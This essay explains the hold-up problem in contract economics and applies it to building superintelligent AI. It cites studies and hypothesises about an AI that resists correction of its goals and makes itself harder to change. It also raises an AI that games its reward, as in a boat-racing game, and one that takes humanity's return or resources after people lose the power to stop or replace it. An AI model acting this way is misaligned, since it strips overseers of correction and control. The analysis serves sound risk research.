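# The hold-up problem and humanity's investment in building AI

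## How a sunk investment can be expropriated

In the economics of contracts, the hold-up problem arises when one party makes an irreversible investment of money or effort in a relationship, and the other party then exploits this to force better terms for itself. Economists developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, at first to explain why firms make some inputs themselves and buy others, and have since applied it to wages, research and corporate finance. They are most interested in how it affects the decision to invest, because people who see a hold-up coming invest less than would be worthwhile, or don't invest at all.

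### The printing press

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained the problem with an invented example. A printer owns and runs a press for a publisher, who has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day, and its purchase price, spread over its working life, adds another $4,000 a day, so the printer just breaks even. Moving the press elsewhere would be worth $1,000 a day to the printer. A second publisher could use it where it stands, but would pay at most $3,500 a day.

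Suppose the first publisher now claims to be having a bad year and refuses to pay more than $4,000 a day. The printer loses $1,500 a day at that price but will still accept it, because the second publisher's $3,500 is worse and moving the press is worse again. The printer would never have bought the press if the publisher had offered $4,000 at the start, but now it has a sunk cost, an outlay that no later decision can recover. The sunk cost is $3,000 of the press's $4,000 daily cost, since the printer could still get $1,000 a day back by moving the press.

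Because that money is gone whether or not the printer stays, the publisher can cut into the printer's return without driving the printer off. The part of a return that someone can take this way is called a quasi-rent, and its size depends on the investor's alternatives. If nobody else at the site wanted the press, the publisher could cut the printer's income by up to $3,000 a day before the printer left. If a second publisher offered $3,500 a day, the printer would switch once the first paid less than that, so $2,000 a day would be at risk.

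A quasi-rent can be expropriated without a monopoly in the usual sense. Any number of printers may compete for the job. The winner becomes exposed when the press is installed, because a press that could have gone to any customer now suits only one. Conversely, as Klein and colleagues pointed out, an owner who is protected from competition but can move the asset freely between users earns a monopoly rent and has no quasi-rent to lose.

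A relationship-specific investment is spending that is worth more inside one relationship than anywhere else. Whether a printing press qualifies depends on its customers as well as the machine. Book publishers plan far ahead and can use presses anywhere in the United States, so a book printer who loses one customer can serve another. Newspapers have less time, so a newspaper press depends much more on the paper it serves.

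The printer had an agreement at $5,500, but suing the publisher may not enforce it. The claim of hard times may be impossible to disprove, some aspects of quality are very hard to write into a contract, and even where the terms are clear, a lawsuit may take longer than one side can wait. An incomplete contract is an agreement that leaves some contingencies unsettled or depends on facts no court can verify, though Schmitz (2001), in *The Hold-Up Problem and Incomplete Contracts*, observed that economists have no clear definition of the term. Most of the models he surveyed assume that both parties can see what the goods are worth to each of them but neither can prove it to a judge.

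So the parties renegotiate the agreed terms after the investment, because both prefer the new terms to the alternative they then face. The printer accepts $4,000 voluntarily, but only in the sense that $4,000 is better than $3,500. The printer can also pressure the newspaper. A newspaper with no other press available suffers badly from a stoppage, so the printer might report breakdowns or unusual maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. Klein and colleagues thought this was perhaps the more realistic version.

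In a hold-up of this kind, the investor can still refuse the terms, which guarantees them a minimum return. Expropriation removes that minimum, because it means taking the return or the asset outright, without needing the investor's consent. Klein and colleagues thought the relevance of their analysis to private investment in politically unstable countries "painfully obvious". A government that can rewrite property rights does not need to bargain with the owner of a factory.

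### From Williamson to Hart and Moore

Williamson (2009), in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, revisited his 1971 explanation of why firms make some inputs themselves. Many suppliers may bid for a contract at the outset, but once the winner has invested in assets that suit one buyer, competition gives way to an exchange between two parties who depend on each other. This dependence can exist from the start or develop over time, as when workers learn a job that exists at only one firm. Every complex contract is incomplete because people cannot foresee everything, so when something large and unexpected happens, the two sides have to bargain with each other or lose a lot.

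Williamson worried mainly about the bargaining itself. *Economic Governance* (2009), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper for his prize, explains that bargaining is more wasteful when partners are hard to replace, because each side has more to gain by haggling and more is lost if the talks fail.

Klein and colleagues focused on the quasi-rent, which gave economists a way to measure how much an investor could lose. They credited Victor Goldberg, who had written about a "hold up" problem in government regulation two years earlier. Watson and Wignall credit both Williamson and Klein's group with first describing the problem, and list Paul Grout among the first to analyze it.

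*Investment and Wages in the Absence of Binding Contracts* (Grout, 1984) models a firm that buys capital and a union that bargains over wages. Without a binding contract, any union bargaining power lowers investment. The firm behaves as though capital cost more than its purchase price, and the difference grows with the union's power. Grout also found that the union itself is worse off when its power exceeds a critical level.

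Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked in 1986 who should own the assets, given that ownership improves a party's position in later bargaining. Two years later, Hart and John Moore modeled parties who sign a contract and can then renegotiate it over several rounds, up to a last date for trade. Grout's firm and union had no binding contract. According to Schmitz's survey, Hart and Moore found that a contract can secure efficient investment if only one side invests, and does so for its own benefit, but not if both sides must invest. The second result depends on their assumption that courts cannot enforce a promise to trade a set amount.

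### The model

These models differ a good deal in their details. A simple version, enough for most purposes, goes as follows.

1. The investor spends an amount i. No enforceable contract fixes the price that the investor will receive later.
2. The spending creates value v(i), provided the two parties go on working together. More spending creates more value, though each extra dollar adds less than the one before.
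3. The parties bargain over v(i). If they fail to agree, the investor still gets a fraction λ of it from the best use available elsewhere, and the other party gets nothing. The amount λv(i) is the investor's disagreement payoff.
4. If they do agree, there is an extra (1 − λ)v(i) to share. The investor gets a fraction β of that extra amount, where β stands for the investor's bargaining power.

Altogether the investor receives λv(i) + β(1 − λ)v(i). This is s·v(i), where

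s = λ + β(1 − λ).

The printing press example roughly fits this if the agreed price counts as the full value. After running costs, the press earns $4,000 a day with the first publisher and would earn $2,000 with the second, so λ is 1/2. When the first publisher cuts the price to $4,000, the printer is left with $2,500 after running costs, which is a quarter of the way from $2,000 to $4,000. So β is 1/4 and s is 5/8.

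The cost i does not affect the price the parties negotiate, even if both know exactly what the investor spent, because the money is gone whether or not they agree.

An investor who foresees this chooses i to maximize s·v(i) − i, and so invests until s·v′(i) = 1, where v′(i) is the value added by the last dollar. The two parties' combined gain would be largest if investment continued until v′(i) = 1, when the last dollar adds exactly one dollar of value. If s is 1/2, the investor stops while the last dollar still adds two dollars of value, forgoing further investment that would have returned more to the two parties together than it cost. The investor acts as if each dollar of investment cost 1/s dollars, which is the simplest form of Grout's surcharge on capital.

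According to Schmitz's survey, no accepted theory predicts how two parties will bargain, so the value of β has to be assumed. Some economists suppose that a coin flip decides which party makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, so that each expects half the surplus. Others assume an even split directly. The choice of β matters a lot for the numbers, but less for the direction of the result.

An outside alternative, such as the one λ describes, protects investment only to the extent that it improves with the investment. Suppose the investor could fall back on a fixed sum d, whatever the amount spent. The investor would then receive d + β(v(i) − d). This is more than the investor would get with no alternative, but each extra dollar of value would still bring in only β dollars, so the investor would spend no more.

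In an invented example, v(i) = 20√i. The last dollar invested adds 10/√i in value, which equals 1 when i is 100, so the efficient investment is 100. It creates value of 200 and a net surplus of 100. If the investor has no outside use for the investment (λ = 0) and half the bargaining power (β = 1/2), s is 1/2. The investor then gains only 5/√i from the last dollar and stops where that equals 1, at an investment of 25. This creates value of 100 and a net surplus of 75. Each party gets 50 of the value, but the investor has paid 25, so the investor comes out 25 ahead and the other party 50 ahead.

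| Investor's share s | Investment | Value created | Investor's net gain | Other party's gain | Net surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 56.25 | 150 | 56.25 | 37.5 | 93.75 |
| 1/2 | 25 | 100 | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| 1/4 | 6.25 | 50 | 6.25 | 37.5 | 43.75 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 20 | 1 | 18 | 19 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example investment is always 100s². At an even split it falls by three quarters, but the surplus falls by only one quarter because the investor first holds back the dollars that would have done the least good. As s falls further, the investor also holds back more productive dollars, and both investment and surplus approach zero as s does.

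The other party's column rises and then falls, as Grout found for the union. Taking half of the value yields 50, but taking nine tenths yields only 18 because there is much less value to take. The other party would therefore gain by promising in advance to take a smaller share. But once the investor has put the money in, the other party would gain more by breaking that promise, and an investor who understands this will ignore the promise unless something makes it binding.

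### Unfair division and missing investment

Most people who hear the story of the printing press object that it is unfair, because the printer kept to the bargain and the publisher broke it. The model measures a different harm, and in the example either harm can occur without the other.

If the investor trusts the other party completely and spends the efficient 100, but all the power lies on the other side (λ and β are both zero), the other party takes the whole 200 and the investor loses 100. The net surplus is still 100, so nothing is wasted. If the investor sees this coming and spends nothing, nobody breaks a promise or loses money, but the surplus of 100 is never created. In general, unlike the usual victim of a robbery, an investor with foresight never ends up poorer in this model than by staying out.

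An advance payment can also change the division of the gains without changing the investment. With an even split, the investor gains 25 and the other party gains 50. If the other party unconditionally pays the investor 12.5 at the outset, each ends up with 37.5. Investment is still 25, because the investor receives the payment regardless of how much they invest. Changing the investment requires a change in s.

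Economists concentrate on the missing investment partly because of how they measure efficiency. Once the money is in, bargaining only divides a fixed sum between the parties, and efficiency is usually measured by the total. Parties who expect a lopsided division can also correct for it beforehand, as with the 12.5, whereas the value of an investment nobody made is lost to both. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this focus as a shift away from the concerns of Williamson, who had studied the cost of settling conflicts. Later theorists showed that incomplete contracts can do damage even if the parties settle every conflict without waste. The division may still matter, but a measure that adds the two shares together doesn't show which party ends up with the 200.

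The best-known real case, that of Fisher Body and General Motors, involved a transfer of money and some waste, though both have long been disputed. In 1919 Fisher, a maker of car bodies, greatly expanded its capacity to supply General Motors, which agreed to buy all its closed bodies from Fisher for ten years at a price based on cost. In 1922 General Motors wanted new body plants next to its own assembly plants, which the contract did not cover. Fisher resisted until General Motors agreed to put up half of the additional capital. The pricing formula, designed to give Fisher a return on its own capital, did not change, so a good deal of money moved from General Motors to Fisher. General Motors could not buy the bodies elsewhere because the clause that protected Fisher's investment forbade it.

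Ronald Coase, whose 1937 article founded this field, objected that every plant Fisher built in 1922–24 was next to a General Motors assembly plant. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, agreed but argued that a hold-up had still taken place. On his account, Fisher refused to build the plants until General Motors gave it a better deal. The plants were still built in the right places, so the hold-up changed only how the two companies divided the gains. Production was inefficient in 1925–26, when talks over the purchase of the rest of Fisher dragged on and Buick bodies were still made in Detroit, although a plant in Flint would have been more efficient.

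Coase had also compared this sort of opportunism to fraud. Klein replied that a hold-up requires no deception. It requires only that conditions change in a way the parties did not foresee in their contract, and that the stronger party values its reputation less than the gain on offer. This seems right, so checking that a partner is honest at signing does not rule out a hold-up later.

### How general the prediction is

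Investment that never happened is hard to document, so some of the better evidence concerns the precautions firms take against hold-up. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences cites Paul Joskow's studies of coal mines and power plants, which found short and rudimentary contracts where specificity was low. Where a plant and a mine depended heavily on each other, the contracts ran for as long as fifty years, or one firm owned both. Firms evidently take the danger seriously, but it is harder to say how much investment it prevents.

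Theory also does not always predict underinvestment. Faruk Gul showed in 2001 that an investor with no bargaining power may still invest close to the efficient amount, provided that the other party cannot observe the investment and can revise its offers often. A buyer who does not know how much a seller has cut costs cannot set a price that captures exactly that saving. Pei and Vairo (2023), in *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption*, found that the problem returns if each side can build a reputation for refusing to compromise, but only when the new technology is valuable enough. When the saving is large, the buyer is tempted to risk offering a low price that only a seller who has adopted the technology could accept. They suggest that this may partly explain why some farmers in Pakistan have been slow to plant pest-resistant cotton, though they acknowledge that poor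 access to credit could also explain it.

Secrecy does not help with a cooperative investment, one whose direct benefit goes to the other party. If a seller's spending makes the goods worth more to the buyer, but the buyer cannot see the spending, the seller has no reason to invest.

Underinvestment also depends on when the parties invest. In the simple model, the investor spends once and then bargains. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, let the parties keep investing until they agree on terms, and found that underinvestment need not follow if both are patient enough. This seriously qualifies the simple model for relationships that grow in stages, but less so where one large outlay comes before the bargaining.

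*The Hold-Up Problem, Innovations, and Limited Liability* (Schmitz 2012) describes an exception. An inventor does research, and a customer then pays the inventor to develop the result into a product. In the basic version, an inventor with all the bargaining power invests efficiently and one with none invests nothing, as in the table above. The result changes if the inventor has no wealth. The customer then can't penalize failure, so even with all the bargaining power it has to offer a reward large enough to make the inventor work hard on the product. Better inventions take more work to develop and so need larger rewards. In Schmitz's illustrative figures, a better invention raises the joint surplus by 3 but the inventor's own gain by about 4.1, so the inventor does too much research instead of too little. This happens only because the customer still needs the inventor's effort after the research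 is finished. If the customer could develop the product alone, an inventor without bargaining power would again get nothing.

If people pay to build a superintelligent AI, one that outdoes humans at nearly everything, and it holds the stronger position once it exists, humanity could end up in the printer's position, with the money spent and the AI deciding whether humans get a return. In the model's terms, λ would be what humans could still secure without the AI's cooperation, and β their power to bargain for more. Both might fall toward zero at the handover, the point after which humans can no longer stop, punish or replace the AI. Economists have proposed that investors protect themselves by owning the asset, by writing contracts that withstand renegotiation, or by relying on the other side's interest in future dealings. A fourth possibility, from decision theory, is a counterparty that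 honors past bargains as a matter of policy. Each of these protections works among people or firms because something makes the stronger party comply, so the questions for each are what makes it comply and whether that would still operate after humans had lost their leverage.

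## Does building AI fit the model?

The printer's story depends on three facts: the printer paid for a press that suits one customer, no court will reliably enforce the agreed price, and the publisher still wants a newspaper printed. Building a superintelligent AI only partly fits this story, and some of the similarities would end at the handover.

### Incomplete contracts in AI research

Researchers have already applied the theory of incomplete contracts to AI, but mostly to other questions. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) used it to explain why AI systems end up with the wrong goals. Engineers often train an AI with a reward function, a rule that scores its behavior. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing video game, and it learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield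 compared such a rule to a contract with gaps. Designers, like lawyers, can't foresee every circumstance. They also don't know how to teach a machine some of the things they want, much as a court can't verify some of the things a contract might promise. So they thought AI researchers should expect rewards to be misspecified routinely.

Their paper briefly discusses hold-up. A designer who finds that the original reward was wrong will want to change it, but a powerful AI might resist. The designer might then have to buy the AI out, as an employer sometimes has to pay a worker to give up an old contract, and the original reward would affect the price. An AI that expected this would have a reason to make itself harder to change. This is a hold-up, but it concerns the right to correct the AI's goals, not the money people spent building it.

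Later papers have extended the theory. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and says its implications there are underexplored. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies it to systems that earn high scores without doing what their designers wanted. *Conditional Recall* (2025) connects hold-up to the risk of sharing information with an AI agent that might exploit it. *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments on AI agents that trade with each other.

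*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) presents a full hold-up model in which an AI agent works inside a user's account on somebody else's platform. If the platform may block the agent at will, it can hold up the user and the agent's maker after they have adapted to the platform, so they invest too little. If the platform may never block the agent, the maker invests too little in safety, because other people bear some of the harm. Zhang and Xu favor a compromise in which the platform must admit agents that meet a certified standard.

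None of these works makes the full argument that humanity's spending on AI is a sunk investment whose return a superintelligent AI could take. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, observed that economists have written little about existential risk from AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, probably comes closest. Mohseni used bargaining theory to work out when humans would stay better off than they were before AI, rather than whether they would recover what they spent.

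### Who pays and who would lose

The printer both pays and loses. With AI, the people who pay and the people who would lose are only partly the same.

Technology companies and their shareholders pay for most of the chips and data centers. Writers and artists have contributed too. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes how AI firms have scraped training data from online sources, largely without the creators' consent and without paying or crediting them. The creators had already put in their effort, but the firms did not bargain with them, so this looks more like expropriation than hold-up. The return also went to companies rather than to an AI. *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) discusses ways of paying creators, including a fund that the image library Shutterstock set up for its contributors and a statutory license that the European Union has considered.

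The usual prediction of underinvestment may well hold for these creators, because they have less reason to make something new if an AI will use it to produce a substitute. *Market Design for AI* presents a model in which incentives weaken more for the most innovative creators than for those who follow common trends.

Most people have not bought the chips or written much of the training data, but AI could still leave them worse off. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which owners of capital no longer need workers, soldiers or inventors, and so have no reason to keep supporting public education or democratic institutions. Most people would then lose their leverage over the owners of AI, even if those owners still fully controlled the AI.

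In a related result, Mohseni shows that if an AI can get an input it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut one another until each receives only its disagreement payoff, however badly the AI needs the input. A group that alone controls something indispensable, such as the supply of chips, can do well while everyone else does badly. Treating humanity as a single investor is therefore risky.

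An investor in the simple model can avoid a loss by keeping the money, but someone who never invested in AI doesn't have that option and could lose more than anyone put in. In Mohseni's model, the human disagreement payoff can fall below what people had before AI existed, because an AI might outbid or fight them for land, energy and materials.

### Chips, courts and what the AI still needs

Much of the spending goes on equipment with other uses. According to S&P Global (2026), Google's parent company Alphabet is putting about 60 percent of its planned capital spending for 2026 into servers and the rest into data centers and networking equipment. This hardware can run different AI models and do some other kinds of computing. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, expects six to eight comparable leading models to coexist within two or three years, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an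 account of the company's October call with investors. A data center is therefore more like a book press than a newspaper press. Spending on training a model is more specific because it produces only that model, though researchers can use what they learned on the next one.

But an alternative use protects an owner only as long as the owner can choose it, so specificity matters much less when the other party can take the asset. If humans could no longer take a chip away from an AI, the chip's ability to run a different AI wouldn't help them, and λ would be zero no matter how versatile the hardware was.

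Courts have power over the people who build AI today, and artists are already suing AI companies over training data. An AI agent is harder to sue because, as Hadfield and Koh (2025) pointed out in *An Economy of AI Agents*, it has no legal identity. Lawmakers could hold a registered person or company responsible for each agent. They could also make agents legal persons, as they did with corporations, but each agent would then need its own assets that a court could seize.

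Either arrangement requires a state that can enforce a court's judgment. The textbook hold-up problem assumes the state has this power and that the court only lacks the facts. After the handover, the court's judgment could not be enforced, so even a contract that covered every contingency would be no better than an incomplete one. Mohseni considered whether laws might still bind an AI after humans had lost their leverage. Either another AI or a constraint inside the AI itself would have to enforce them, and in both cases humans would be relying on alignment.

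The remaining condition is that the stronger party still wants something from the weaker one. Mohseni's model shows how much an AI's need for humans might protect them if it cared nothing for their welfare. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help. Human cooperation then adds the fraction 1 − θ, and the AI will give up at most that fraction of all resources to keep it. If humans need a share h to be as well off as they were before AI, a bargain that leaves them better off is possible only if

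h < 1 − θ.

Suppose humans need a fifth of all resources. An AI that could produce 70 percent of its output alone would give up to 30 percent of resources to keep human help, so humans might come out ahead. If it could produce 90 percent alone, it would give up at most 10 percent. Even at 70 percent, the outcome depends on bargaining power, and an AI with nearly all of it would give people only enough to keep them working or to match their disagreement payoff. Making the AI more capable doesn't change the condition if θ stays the same, because its output alone and its output with help rise in the same proportion.

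Humans also have leverage if they can inflict losses on the AI when bargaining fails. This leverage depends on the size of the loss relative to the AI's total output. A loss of 10 units is a tenth of an output of 100 but only a hundredth of an output of 1,000, so the leverage shrinks as the AI's output grows unless the losses humans can inflict grow as fast.

The handover is not complete while humans can still punish the AI by withholding something it needs. Once it is complete, they have nothing to offer that an indifferent AI would trade for, and if it takes what they have, the correct term is expropriation. Hold-up is therefore a danger mainly before then, when an AI already has a strong position but still depends on people. However, an AI that doesn't need humans might also want nothing they have and leave them alone, which Mohseni accepts as possible. Thompson also argues that even a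 misaligned superintelligence would sometimes do better by trading than by stealing.

### Bargaining with an AI that does not exist yet

The printer and the publisher could sign an agreement before anyone bought the press. When a company starts to build an AI, the AI doesn't exist yet, so it can't sign an agreement and has no record of keeping its word. Developers build AI in stages, so they could ask an existing system to make promises. But those promises would have to bind a more capable successor, which might have different goals.

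Mohseni studied an easier case, in which the same AI exists in two periods with the same goals but has more power in the second. Humans can halt its development after the first period, and do so if they expect to be worse off under the later terms. Sometimes both sides would have gained from continuing on terms that the AI could promise but could not commit to. The halted development is then close to the missing investment in the hold-up model. Mohseni concluded that people should build devices for committing an AI to future terms while they can still halt its development, because any later device would reflect the AI's greater bargaining power.

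An AI that doesn't exist also has no money, so it can't pay the investor in advance, as the counterparty could in the first section's example, or deposit a bond that it would lose if it later demanded more than the agreed share. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), which is mainly about deals between people and between states, mentions that anyone who wants to pledge a future windfall faces the same obstacle, because escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed to, can't hold wealth that nobody has yet. Developers could give an early AI some assets to pledge, but if the AI broke its promise, humans would at best get their own money back.

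### Choosing the other party's goals

Unlike the printer, who has to take the publisher as it is, the builders of an AI have some influence over what it wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called this a seemingly critical difference from ordinary contracting, where people arrive with their own interests. Alignment means giving an AI the goals its makers intend. If alignment succeeded completely, the conflict that the hold-up model depends on would disappear, because an AI that cared about human welfare as much as humans do would gain nothing by taking the return on their investment.

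Economists propose resolving some conflicts of interest between an owner and a manager by selling the firm to the manager, who then bears the consequences of every decision. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought the equivalent for an AI would be to give it the goals humans really have. For example, a social network might reward its photo-tagging system for the network's growth and reputation as well as for correct tags, so that an offensive mistake would count against the system even if nobody had foreseen it. But they expected any such specification to remain incomplete. A system trained on a reward that differs from what people value may act strategically to protect that reward.

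Partial alignment may not be enough. Mohseni supposed that an AI gives some weight to human welfare and the rest to a goal of its own. Consider an AI that doesn't need humans and has all the bargaining power, and suppose that an extra unit of resources does r times as much for its own goal as for human welfare, measured at the point where people are as well off as they were before AI. To leave them at least that well off, the AI must give their welfare a weight of at least

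r / (1 + r).

A weight of 0.5 is enough if r is 1, but the weight must be 0.9 if r is 9 and 0.99 if r is 99. These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two payoffs, so they don't measure how well aligned any real system is. Mohseni's claim is about how the required weight changes as the AI becomes more capable. If the AI's appetite for resources has no limit and r keeps rising with its capability, the required weight approaches 1. If technology makes resources more useful to people just as fast, r stops rising and less than perfect alignment is enough.

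The simple model treats the investor's share, s, as fixed, but spending on alignment is an attempt to raise it. The printer could not have used part of the press budget to make the publisher more generous, whereas AI developers can try to do this with AI, though they may not find out whether it worked until after the handover.

### Why companies still invest so much

In the hold-up model, investors who foresee a hold-up invest too little, but companies are spending enormous sums on AI. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 capital spending plans of four large American companies. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts their combined total at nearly three times what it was two years earlier.

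| Company | Plan in January 2026 | Plan in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts five companies' planned spending at up to $828 billion. Not all of this is for AI. Amazon's plan is mostly for AI but also covers robots and satellites (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*). Amazon spent only $128 billion in 2025.

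The model predicts less investment than would be efficient, and nobody knows how much would be efficient for a technology that might transform the economy, so high spending alone doesn't refute the model. But there is little sign that fear of a future hold-up is restraining these companies. When Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October, Fitzgerald attributed the cut to other firms delivering capacity late. Shareholders have been worrying about cash flow.

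Whether holding back is wasteful also depends on whose gains count. Economists call the printer's caution wasteful because they count the publisher's gains as much as the printer's. If the other party is an AI and only human gains count, people who hold back because the AI will take most of the return are choosing the amount that is best for humans, given the share they can expect to keep.

Companies may be spending because they expect to get their money back before any handover, which would leave them with much less to lose in a later hold-up. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at its cloud computing business rose 39.3 percent in the third quarter, to an annual rate of $184 billion. The business's operating profit rose 55 percent, to $17.8 billion for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

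A modest risk of a handover would not change the decision much either. Suppose an investor expects to recover the cost within five years and sees a 10 percent chance that an AI will take everything during that time. The expected return falls by at most a tenth. In the first section's example, an investor who expects to keep a share of 0.9 would invest 81 instead of 100.

Good evidence supports this explanation, but it doesn't cover everything. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was negative $42.4 billion over the year to September, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "our investments are paying off" (Meta, 2026), but the company's free cash flow also turned negative in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Jassy expects Amazon's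 cloud business to reach a trillion dollars in annual revenue within five to ten years. If the handover could come that soon, some of the return that justifies today's spending would arrive after it.

Investors may also trust that alignment will work, or that humans will stay in charge anyway. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, whom Mohseni cites, argues that AI systems will remain subservient however intelligent they become, because humans set their goals. An investor who believes this has no reason to hold back. Other investors may not have thought about the handover. Carvalho cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 62 percent of respondents expected AI to have a major effect on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28 percent expected it to affect their own jobs. This is weak evidence about corporate boards, but it suggests that people can accept a forecast without applying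 it to themselves. Confidence and inattention would both lead to high investment, so we can't tell them apart from the spending figures.

### When other people bear the loss

Companies with perfect foresight might also invest heavily if most of the loss would fall on other people. Suppose a developer spends 20 on an AI system and earns 30 from it before anything goes wrong, while everyone else faces a 40 percent chance of losing 50. The developer gains 10 and the others lose 20 on average, for an expected net loss of 10.

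The developer received all the money it expected, so nobody has held it up. The problem here is overinvestment, whereas the hold-up model predicts underinvestment. The project would be worthwhile for society only if the chance of the loss were below 20 percent. If the developer had to pay half of any loss, its expected profit would fall to zero.

Rivalry makes restraint harder. If a competitor would build the same system anyway, a developer that stays out gives up its own gain of 10 without reducing the 40 percent risk to others. Jassy told investors that Amazon must invest to keep its lead. Rivalry might also weaken an AI's reason to repay its makers, if they would have built it without any prospect of repayment.

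A project can suffer from hold-up, which leads to too little investment, and also cause losses to outsiders, which leads to too much. In the first section's example, the efficient investment is 100. If each dollar invested also causes outsiders an expected loss of one dollar, the efficient investment falls to 25, which is what an investor who expects to keep half the value would spend. That figure counts the other party's gains. If the other party is an AI and only human gains count, the best amount is 6.25, a quarter of what the investor spends. A remedy that gave the investor the whole return but did nothing for outsiders would raise investment to 100, and the outsiders' losses would then cancel the entire surplus.

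## Owning the AI as protection for its creators

A publisher that worries about a hold-up by its printer can buy the press. Economists call this integration, which means bringing both sides' assets under one owner so that neither can withhold them from the other. Companies already own the AIs they build, but how much this protects them depends on what ownership gives an owner.

### Control over whatever the contract leaves out

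In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) objected that earlier economists had not explained what integration changes. When a firm buys its supplier, the supplier's self-interested owner becomes an equally self-interested employee, and it isn't obvious why the employee would behave any better. They argued that the purchase changes who makes the decisions the contract doesn't cover. Suppose a publisher orders some copies of a book and then wants more. If the contract doesn't mention a second print run, whoever owns the press decides whether there will be one. A residual control right is the right to decide how an asset is used when the contract doesn't specify it, and Grossman and Hart defined ownership as holding these rights.

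They also imagined a power plant next to a coal mine. The boiler works badly with impure coal, but there are too many possible impurities to list in a contract. If ash turns out to be the problem, a plant owner who also owns the mine can tell the miners to dig where the coal has less ash. If the mine's owner has bought the plant, they can have the boiler modified to burn the ashy coal. The plant could instead have bought just the right to choose where the miners dig, but only if its managers had known in advance that they would need that right rather than one of many others.

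In the model, the two sides always end up making the efficient decision, because they can renegotiate once they know what the problem is. Ownership affects the price they agree on. If bargaining failed, the owner could simply give the order, and this better fallback gets them more out of the bargaining. Because both sides expect this, integration has the benefit that the owner invests more in the relationship and the drawback that the other side invests less.

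Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, reduced ownership to one right, the right to exclude other people from the asset. A company that owns a factory can fire one worker and keep the rest, while a company that buys from the factory can only stop buying.

Their example is a luxury yacht with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon who is the only possible customer. The chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both of the others to agree, and an equal split among three gives the chef only 80, which doesn't cover the cost. If the tycoon owns it, the chef can ignore the skipper, who is easy to replace, and gets 120. The chef would also get 120 as the yacht's owner. But if the skipper can also spend 100 to add 240, both have a reason to invest only when the tycoon owns the yacht, even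 though the tycoon invests nothing. Ownership by the person the others can't do without can therefore be efficient.

### Which side should own the asset

Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, gives a short derivation of how ownership affects investment. With an even split, each side's payoff comes to half of what its investment is worth inside the relationship plus half of what it would be worth outside. Investors therefore care about the outside value even though, in the model, the parties never separate. With β equal to 1/2, the first section's formula becomes

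s = (1 + λ) / 2.

Suppose two investors each create value of 20√i, as in the first section's example. One owns the asset they both use and could get 60 percent of its investment's value without the other, so λ is 0.6 and s is 0.8. The other owns nothing, so λ is 0 and s is 0.5. The owner invests 64, which creates value of 160 and a net surplus of 96. The non-owner invests 25, for a net surplus of 75, as in the first section. The total surplus is 171 whichever investor owns the asset, compared with 200 if both invested efficiently.

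The choice of owner matters when one side's investment is more productive. If the second investor creates 40√i instead of 20√i, every surplus on that investment is four times as large.

| Owner | Surplus on weaker investment | Surplus on stronger investment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker investor | 96 | 300 | 396 |
| Stronger investor | 75 | 384 | 459 |

Ownership raises the surplus from the weaker investment by 21 and the surplus from the stronger one by 84. The party whose investment matters more should therefore own the asset, provided ownership would improve either side's outside value equally.

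If an AI comes to do most of the research, leaving humanity as the weaker investor, this rule assigns the asset to the AI. Humans would end up with 264 as owners but only 153 as non-owners, counting their share of what the AI's investment creates and subtracting what they spent. The AI would gain 174 from ownership, more than the 111 that humans would lose, so in an ordinary sale it could buy the asset at a price that left both better off. But an AI that doesn't exist yet has nothing to pay with, and nobody could make it pay after the handover. Unless humans can collect the price, they do better by keeping the asset, even though AI ownership would be more efficient.

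The numbers also depend on how the parties bargain. Moore, crediting David de Meza and Ben Lockwood, acknowledges that a different bargaining game can radically change the predictions. In one such game, an alternative helps only if it is better than the deal on offer. The owner in the example would then get 0.6 of the value instead of 0.8, for a net surplus of 84. If λ were 0.4, ownership wouldn't affect the owner's investment at all, because half the value would already be better than the alternative. An owner can also invest too much. In one version of Grossman and Hart's model, it does so because its investment would pay off best in a breakdown, when it could run both firms purely for its own benefit.

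### General Motors and Fisher Body

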